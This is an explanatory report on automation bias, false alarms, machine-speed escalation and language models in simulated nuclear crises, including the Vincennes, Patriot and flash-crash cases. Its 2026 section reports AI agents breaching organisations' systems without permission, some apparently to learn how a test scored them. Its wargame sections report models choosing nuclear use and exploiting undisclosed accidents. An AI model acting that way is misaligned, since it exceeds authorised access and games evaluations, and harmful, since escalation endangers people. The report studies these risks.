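The value of an alarm also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 100, one alarm from the same sensor is about 91 per cent likely to be real. Leaders who wrongly believe the chance is that high will find a false alarm just as convincing.

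These rates are invented, but false indications were common. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none of them was an attack. Two were the computer failures of November and June. Of the other two, one was a falling rocket body picked up by radar, and the other was a Soviet training launch in which submarine missiles took an unusual path.

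### Accurate data and a wrong decision on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, although the ship's sensors were working properly. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The crew tracked the plane on Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks with other information, but whose designers never claimed it could identify an aircraft's type.

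The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that describes what happened. The ship received an ordinary identification code from the airliner, but an operator then also read a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield instead of following the airliner with it, so the code may have come from a different aircraft. He announced an F-14, and only one officer questioned the label, suggesting that it might be a commercial flight. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings.

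Captain Will Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crewman reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, but it was actually climbing. Twenty to 30 seconds later, Rogers gave the order to fire. The airliner was above 13,000 feet, and all 290 people aboard died.

Three other crew members also believed the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The error helped bring down the airliner and also shaped the American government's first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Crowe's first statement, that the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, with the investigators' finding that it was climbing inside the corridor.

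Crowe argued that none of the mistakes was decisive. Any captain would have worried about an unknown aircraft that had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the ship and would not answer, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. But Crowe accepted that the reported descent might have confirmed a decision Rogers was already forming, and he recommended looking at a way to display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The system already had the data, and a simple calculation would have shown that the crewman was wrong.

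### Patriot and the problem of friendly aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system was highly automated when American forces took it to Iraq in 2003, and it served its main purpose. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, certainly destroying eight and probably the ninth.

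Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. In March, one battery classified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar, and in April another classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review explains that the crews saw the computer's classifications as icons on a screen. To question one, an operator had to suspect that a missile icon represented a plane.

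Several protections failed together. The friend-or-foe system, in which an aircraft answers a coded radio signal, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links with other air-defence systems were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The firing procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. Horowitz attributes the shootdowns to automation bias, but the crews also had little other information they could use to correct the machine.

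The Board also pointed to a rare-event problem like the one in missile warning. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If Patriot units had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, they would have had about four false targets and nine real ones. They actually had two false targets, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements hit friendly forces. The procedure was designed for a heavy missile attack, where hesitation would be fatal, and was poorly suited to a war with many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software and displays as well as the training.

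Such mistakes still happen with experienced crews and modern equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. US Central Command described the incident as apparent friendly fire and did not mention AI.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people use an imperfect computer aid. Students did a simple simulated flight task that involved watching gauges and responding to events. Half had an aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event and sometimes recommended the wrong action. The gauges were always correct, so anyone who checked them could catch the aid's errors.

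When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid in about 65 per cent of cases. Failing to notice the event is an error of omission, and following the contradicted recommendation is an error of commission.

In later experiments by the same group, holding people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which casts doubt on any safeguard that relies on two officers watching the same screen. However, the subjects were mostly students with little at stake. A professional crew might check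 more carefully, or less carefully under fire.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice supposedly from a person and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among people who knew the most. The pattern resembles the stages of trust that Horowitz describes elsewhere, though the survey compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. It also sampled the general public, whereas a Patriot operator may know a great deal about his own system and very little about AI.

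People would not necessarily do better without machines. Tired and frightened people misread instruments, as the Vincennes crew did even though their data was accurate. The US Air Force says a system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive when the pilot does not respond has saved more than ten pilots. That task suits automation because the ground's location is known and an unnecessary climb does little harm. Deciding whether a distant aircraft is hostile is much harder, and a mistake may kill everyone aboard.

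The experiment with students gives a rough idea of how good an aid has to be. Suppose people respond correctly to 99 per cent of the events an aid flags, 59 per cent of those it misses, and 97 per cent when they have no aid. The aid then has to flag more than 95 per cent of events for people to do better with it than without it. An aid that flags 90 per cent would leave them worse off. The threshold would be lower for an exhausted crew that missed many events when working unaided.

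### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Two properties make this likely, complexity and tight coupling, and nuclear warning systems have both. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event follows quickly from the last, leaving little time or slack to recover.

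Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers were more hopeful after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work every day with very few accidents. Their high-reliability view was that an organisation can make up for the weaknesses of its parts through leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem make the decision. On an aircraft carrier, for example, a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop flight operations.

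The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the high-reliability view to do well, since these forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents. But he found many near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

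Extra safeguards can create danger. SAC kept a bomber near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken link. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the crash might have looked like an attack. NORAD's filler message was also a safeguard, meant to check that the system worked, but a faulty chip corrupted it so that it falsely showed thousands of missiles.

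Defenders of the high-reliability view can answer that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, and that people learned from them. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. SAC changed its rules so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alerts.

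However, the absence of a disaster is weaker evidence than it seems. If accidental nuclear war had a constant chance of nearly 4 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since the first Soviet test would still be about 5 per cent. The record makes a risk that high unlikely but cannot show that the true risk is tiny. Sagan also thought the same false alarms could have had worse results if they had happened during a political crisis or Soviet missile tests.

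The evidence on whether officials learned from false alarms is also mixed. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers, though its spokesmen thought they occurred two or three times a year. Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but wanted the repairs made with as little publicity as possible. Limiting publicity may have reassured allies, but it also made it harder for outsiders to notice a pattern. Sagan found that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or an individual's mistake, which left the design of the wider system alone. Podvig suggests that it might have helped if the checklists had let operators report that they did not trust the display and did not know why it was behaving that way.

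## Escalation between automated systems at machine speed

Two automated systems could escalate a clash while both work as intended, whereas a false alarm requires a fault or a misreading. For example, one country might program its patrol drones to close in on any ship that tracks them with radar, while another programs its ships to track any drone that closes in. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they bring the drone and the ship steadily closer to a fight. Either country could test its own system for years without finding anything wrong.

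The "flash war" hypothesis holds that automated forces could react to one another so quickly that a small clash becomes a war before people can stop it. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crashes", and Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, made an early comparison between the two. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Scharre wrote with Horowitz, explains that even without a malfunction, a machine may follow its programming correctly and still do something its commander would not have wanted. A human officer can make sense of an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but the software of 2021 could not. It is hard to test whether newer models would interpret it as a commander would.

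### How an exchange grows or dies out

The hypothesis depends on how strong each response is compared with the act it answers. If that ratio is always *r*, the *n*th response is *r*ⁿ times as strong as the first act. Taking invented values for illustration, if *r* is 1.3, the third response is about 2.2 times as strong as the first act, the tenth about 14 times and the twentieth about 190 times. If *r* is 0.8, the twentieth response has about 1 per cent of the strength of the first act, and the exchange dies out.

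Whether an exchange escalates depends on how strong each response is relative to the one before it. Speed determines how many responses take place before anyone can intervene. If a commander needs five minutes to understand what is happening and each response takes ten seconds, there will be 30 responses first. If each is 1.3 times as strong as the one before, the 30th will be about 2,600 times as strong as the initial act. If each response takes ten minutes, the commander can step in before the first one. Fast systems are much less worrying when each response is weaker than the one before, because the exchange shrinks even if nobody intervenes.

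A forced pause after the third response would hold the exchange at about 2.2 times the first act, but escalation would resume afterwards unless somebody used the pause to change the orders.

If one side answers each attack with 1.3 times the force it received and the other with 0.7 times, each pair of responses multiplies the violence by 0.91, so it slowly fades. One state can therefore stop the escalation by itself, but only by hitting back less hard than it was hit, which its rival may take for weakness. It also can't be sure how much restraint is enough, because that depends on the rival's secret software.

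### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems driving one another to extremes comes from finance. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

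Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. At 2.41 they began to sell what they had bought. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although demand from longer-term investors had not risen to match. Within 14 seconds, high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price had fallen by over 5 per cent in four and a half minutes when the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

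Trading in individual companies' shares was then disrupted too. Many firms' programs had paused automatically when prices fell, and some firms left the market altogether, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 per cent from those 20 minutes earlier. According to the SEC, the Dow Jones index was down 9.16 per cent at its lowest point, but the main indices closed only about 3 per cent down. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) gives the temporary loss as $862 billion.

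The fund's program followed its users' instructions. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trades account by account and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as in the three days before. Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, discussed these traders in a 2010 speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. He rejected both the view that they had directly caused the wave of selling and the view that they had steadied the market, but said they "did ride that wave down".

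Deliberate deception also contributed to the crash. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a British trader admitted that he had spent hours that day placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. They made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market, and he withdrew them at 2.40, just before the steepest fall. His orders added to the imbalance but did not cause the crash alone. An armed force that knew how its rival's systems react could likewise provoke them on purpose, and a flash war might begin if the provocation escalated beyond what was intended.

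### Why armies lack a circuit breaker

Before the crash of May 2010, American markets had circuit breakers, which stop all trading when prices fall too far. They did not trigger because the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any S&P 500 share that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, mistaken trades sometimes set off these pauses, so in 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the market-wide thresholds to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500. That index was down 8.58 per cent at its lowest point in the crash, so the new rules would have stopped the whole market for 15 minutes.

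The Chicago exchange's five-second pause worked because every trade in the contract went through that exchange. According to Berman, the trading firms' own pauses came at different times and made matters worse. Rival militaries have no shared system that can pause both sides at once, so a navy that switches off its automatic defences during a clash is exposed to an enemy that leaves its own on.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an American battalion commander and two academics, proposes that governments agree on a measure of escalation, based on things like the number of combatants and the spread of the fighting. A treaty would require every military AI system to pause or scale back its attacks when the measure rose faster than a set threshold, though surveillance would continue. The paper acknowledges that this might favour an aggressor who stayed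 below the threshold. An aggressor could also seize an island and then push the fighting over the threshold, so that the pause protected its gains. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not removed the mechanism from its software.

Financial exchanges could also undo much of the damage by cancelling trades, but the sinking of a ship is irreversible. A military pause would therefore have to come before the first serious losses, when the evidence that anything is wrong is weakest.

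### Would armed forces give machines that much control?

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025 that competition may leave generals little choice but to give up control, even though he doesn't think they want to. He quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Each side may then speed up its own decisions because it expects the other to do the same.

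Warships have had automatic modes against incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, because people cannot react in time. Scharre expects this kind of machine control to spread over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight along an entire front. People would then give only general directions, like coaches on the sidelines. He worries that they could not control escalation and would not know how to end a war fought at that speed.

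Escalation at machine speed could happen even if people still make the decisions. CNAS notes that software that only advises could create the same pressure for speed. In a fictional scenario from NDU Press (2018), American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange less than two hours into a crisis, although neither side has used fully autonomous weapons. The scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but it illustrates how leaders could approve every step without time to ask whether the previous one had been necessary.

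Physical limits slow most fighting. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover ten kilometres, so 20 successive responses at that distance would take two hours, however quickly the software decided. Forces also run out of weapons. If the first attack used ten drones and each response was 1.3 times as large as the one before, the twentieth response would need about 1,900. This objection is strong for armies and fleets that start far apart, but weaker for forces already within missile range of each other, as ships often are in a standoff.

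Commanders can also limit where a system may operate, what it may attack and how many times it may fire before it needs a new order. A limit of three shots would work much like the forced pause in the example. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, argues that common fears about autonomy overlook the larger process through which armed forces use weapons, and it finds the risk low. But it measures that risk in civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces, and a weapon could hit only lawful enemy targets and still widen a war. Commanders also have to set limits before they know what the crisis will look like, and Scharre argues that they will loosen them if they start to lose.

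The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a clash does not become a war without mobilisation, new orders and usually a decision by political leaders, who can decline to go further. The United States, for example, took no military action after losing its drone over the Black Sea in 2023. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that, for political reasons, people will probably have to suffer and die for wars to end. If wars end for political reasons, machines are unlikely to fight one from beginning to end by themselves.

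The more plausible danger is therefore a brief clash between automated systems, which humans then escalate. Two groups of ships might fight for 90 seconds and leave 200 sailors dead. Both governments would then face a crisis neither had chosen, with public anger and unreliable accounts of who fired first. They could still back down, but doing so would be much harder than before the clash.

### Why cyber operations fit best

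Most of these limits are weak in computer networks. An attack can cross the world in less than a second, and a program can copy itself using almost no resources, so distance and ammunition don't restrict responses as they do with drones. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in this field, where much activity already happens at machine speed. Defence is also harder to tell from attack, because a program that follows an intruder back to its source may break into a foreign network.

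Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and another country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened (*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Reuters, published in The Straits Times, September 2026). The danger is greater if the network involved also serves nuclear forces, as in SIPRI's example of inadvertent escalation.

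Even here the loop may die out. Attackers often need a long time to find a way into a valuable network, and they may lose that access once the victim notices. Scharre points out that people, not the malware itself, designed each new variant of Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet. Software that adapts by itself would remove that delay. Governments have also treated cyberattacks as a milder option than bombing, as the United States did after Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in 2019. That suggests a ratio below 1, at least when people choose the response.

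### The 2026 incidents and the problem of attribution

In 2026 AI companies learned that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers an attack of 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a security test had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After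 Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer.

These incidents show that software can carry out what looks like an organised attack when no government has ordered one. They involved American companies' agents, and none was a flash war or led to any known military response. If the probed sites had belonged to a Chinese ministry, investigators in Beijing might have traced the activity to American computers, but they would have had no easy way to tell whether an American agency was behind it.

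Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the American government had denied during that week that the attack came from the United States, it would have been honest but wrong, because nobody yet knew the source. According to the experts in the Reuters report, a government under attack may have only minutes to decide.

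Attributing an attack by an autonomous system means working out who carried it out and whether anyone intended it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution notes that such a system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell any of these from a deliberate attack. Frequent accidents could make a truthful claim that an attack was accidental easier to believe, but they would also give a deliberate attacker an excuse.

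Jiang proposes a hotline through which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was unauthorised or still under investigation. Washington and Beijing have since announced a channel for AI incidents. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, also cited by The Straits Times, says Chinese officials may need days or longer to agree on a response before anyone can talk to the Americans. A call delayed that long could not stop an exchange that lasts seconds, though it could still help leaders avoid a larger war afterwards.

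Sisson's main proposal is that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on a rival's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Automatic defences could still block an intruder or disconnect a damaged machine in milliseconds, but striking back at those targets would require a person's order. A country could adopt this rule without waiting for its rival to do the same, and the rule does not depend on anyone answering a hotline. The country's automatic responses would then be less likely to contribute to a cycle of escalation.

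## What crisis simulations show about people and AI models

No two governments with automated forces have gone through a nuclear crisis, so researchers run simulations in which people or AI models play leaders or advisers and respond to invented events. A simulation can show that something is possible under a given set of rules. If the organisers change only one condition, as in the games about drone shootdowns, it can also show what difference that condition makes. But it can't show how often something would happen in a real crisis. If nine games in ten end in nuclear war, the designers may have written a scenario with few other possible endings.

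### Human players

RAND ran a wargame with AI and autonomous systems for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. These findings are in some tension, unless enemies and allies judge the same forces differently. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those of de-escalation.

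RAND calls the work exploratory, and a single game can show that machine speed could cause inadvertent escalation, but not that it usually would. Autonomy settings may also work better as signals in a game than at sea, because a game's organiser can announce them.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports a randomised set of crisis games run in early 2023 to test how uncertainty about a rival great power's use of AI would affect players. Different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally tried to combine several instruments of power whatever the level. If real leaders behave the same way, a rival's AI may neither deter nor frighten them as much as the theory suggests. However, players who only read about a capability may react less strongly than leaders who have just seen it used to sink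 a ship.

A new capability had a clearer effect when players could use it themselves. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes a game that put players on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to calm the crisis or win. They then received a cyber capability for attacking the enemy's nuclear command network. They knew it was uncertain how large its effects would be or how long they would last, but wishful thinking led them to disregard this. Players routinely overestimated such capabilities, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. They acted as if *F*, how bad striking first would be for them, had fallen much further than they had reason to believe.

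Players with little nuclear expertise were the most prone to this overconfidence. Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks AI could inspire the same overconfidence, particularly in new leaders and junior personnel. This inference comes from a game about cyber weapons, but it is plausible because people who dislike all their options tend to welcome a new one without questioning it much.

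### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Researchers have since put language models into similar games. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had a model play eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five models in that study were prone to sudden escalation, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one whose developer had not trained it further on human ratings of its answers, escalated the most. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario affected the models' answers.

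In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had larger conventional forces.

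On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 options ran from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw the options in words, without the numbers Payne used to score them.

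Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons or moving them forward. Payne counted actual nuclear use separately. In the table, a model's game against itself counts twice in the percentages and is left out of the wins.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
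| Reached a threat to attack cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high. They include every choice at or above "limited nuclear use", but two of the higher options are only threats to attack cities. Payne reports three occasions on which a state made such a threat when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. He also says that at least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95 per cent of games, which is the same percentage as for mutual signalling, a separate measure.

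No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The most accommodating choice the models made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. They did this 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their moves. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions unlikely, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

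His scoring rules offer a simpler explanation. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory won the game at once. A concession therefore lost territory unless the other side conceded more. Another rule reduced the value of threats to attack cities until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. The models could see territory changing hands and could have learned which moves gained it. These rules may also be why nuclear threats deterred so little. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves.

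Models behaved differently under the same conditions, which the rules cannot explain. Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as credible and used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Payne takes this as evidence that credibility can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. One game per pairing is not enough to support a general claim about credibility.

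GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. A real government would then have had to deal with the reactions of its enemy's remaining forces and the rest of the world.

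Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the only cause, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. In one, defeat meant the end of the regime. In another, the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and whoever struck first would probably survive. This second scenario in effect gave the model a low *F*, a high *S* and a high *a*, so Schelling's calculation would also favour striking. In that scenario, Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn.

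GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached it twice through accidents that Payne had built into the game. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance that the computer would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the risk of miscalculation seemed. In one of the two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, three steps below. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text is clear that it did not.

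Payne gave each nuclear-level action in his games a 10 per cent chance of an accident. At that rate, a game with 15 such actions has a 79 per cent chance of at least one accident, and 86 per cent of his games had one. Because Payne chose the rate, these figures are no guide to real command systems. The models' responses to accidents are more informative. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and it could have told its opponent. Instead, models sometimes planned to exploit the reputation for unpredictability that the accident had given them, an approach similar to Schelling's threats that leave something to chance.

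### Making models less likely to escalate

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, think users can control much of this behaviour without technical skill. They reran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They ran each version of the game ten times and scored actions from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

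They changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Added request to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
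| Added request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

When this model was asked to write down how to avoid escalation before it acted, its nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten runs to none. Giving it a summary of research on escalation had far less effect.

These are large effects for so little effort, but escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version that Elbaum and Panter tracked day by day. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that conceded everything would score very well, but it would not meet the needs of a commander trying to deter an invasion. Lowering the temperature makes a model stick to its most likely answer. That helps if the answer is mild, but if it is a missile strike, the model will recommend the strike more consistently.

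Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in one game, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. Their results do show that some of the escalation in earlier studies came from settings that a user can change.

### Models as advisers

In August 2026, researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI published a much larger test, in which models recommended a course of action instead of playing a leader. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models. The researchers varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or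 use of nuclear force.

GLM recommended a nuclear option in 23 per cent of these answers and ERNIE in 8 per cent, with the other models in between. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, and Claude never did. GLM and ERNIE are both Chinese, so the developer's nationality is a poor guide to how aggressive a model will be.

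The country a model advised affected its recommendations more than the wording of the prompt did. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. When the prompt included added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The added sentences had no significant effect on the other five models.

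The answers were also unstable. Only the order of the options changed between runs, yet all five runs gave the same answer to just 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a question once could not tell that asking again might produce very different advice.

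Gemini recommended no escalation in a crisis more often than any other model, but it advised against arms-control agreements in 69 per cent of answers. The question format may be partly responsible, because a fixed list of options can make a model look less cooperative than it would be in an open discussion. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation every time.

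Translating a prompt into another language can have a much larger effect than the added sentences did. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country, Alpha, on the last move of a board game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, a nuclear launch would win the game immediately, and its rival, Beta, could not retaliate. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Alpha was losing badly in one version, level in another and comfortably ahead in a third. Each model played each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

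When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was winning, the model launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Switching to Japanese made little difference when Alpha was losing, with launches in 97 per cent of English runs and 90 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese ones, and all French and Portuguese ones. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

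Touchent then used the version in which Alpha was winning, kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely to human suffering. Claude's Japanese answers did mention moral costs more often, but a model produces its reasons and its decision together, so the stated reasons may not have caused the restraint.

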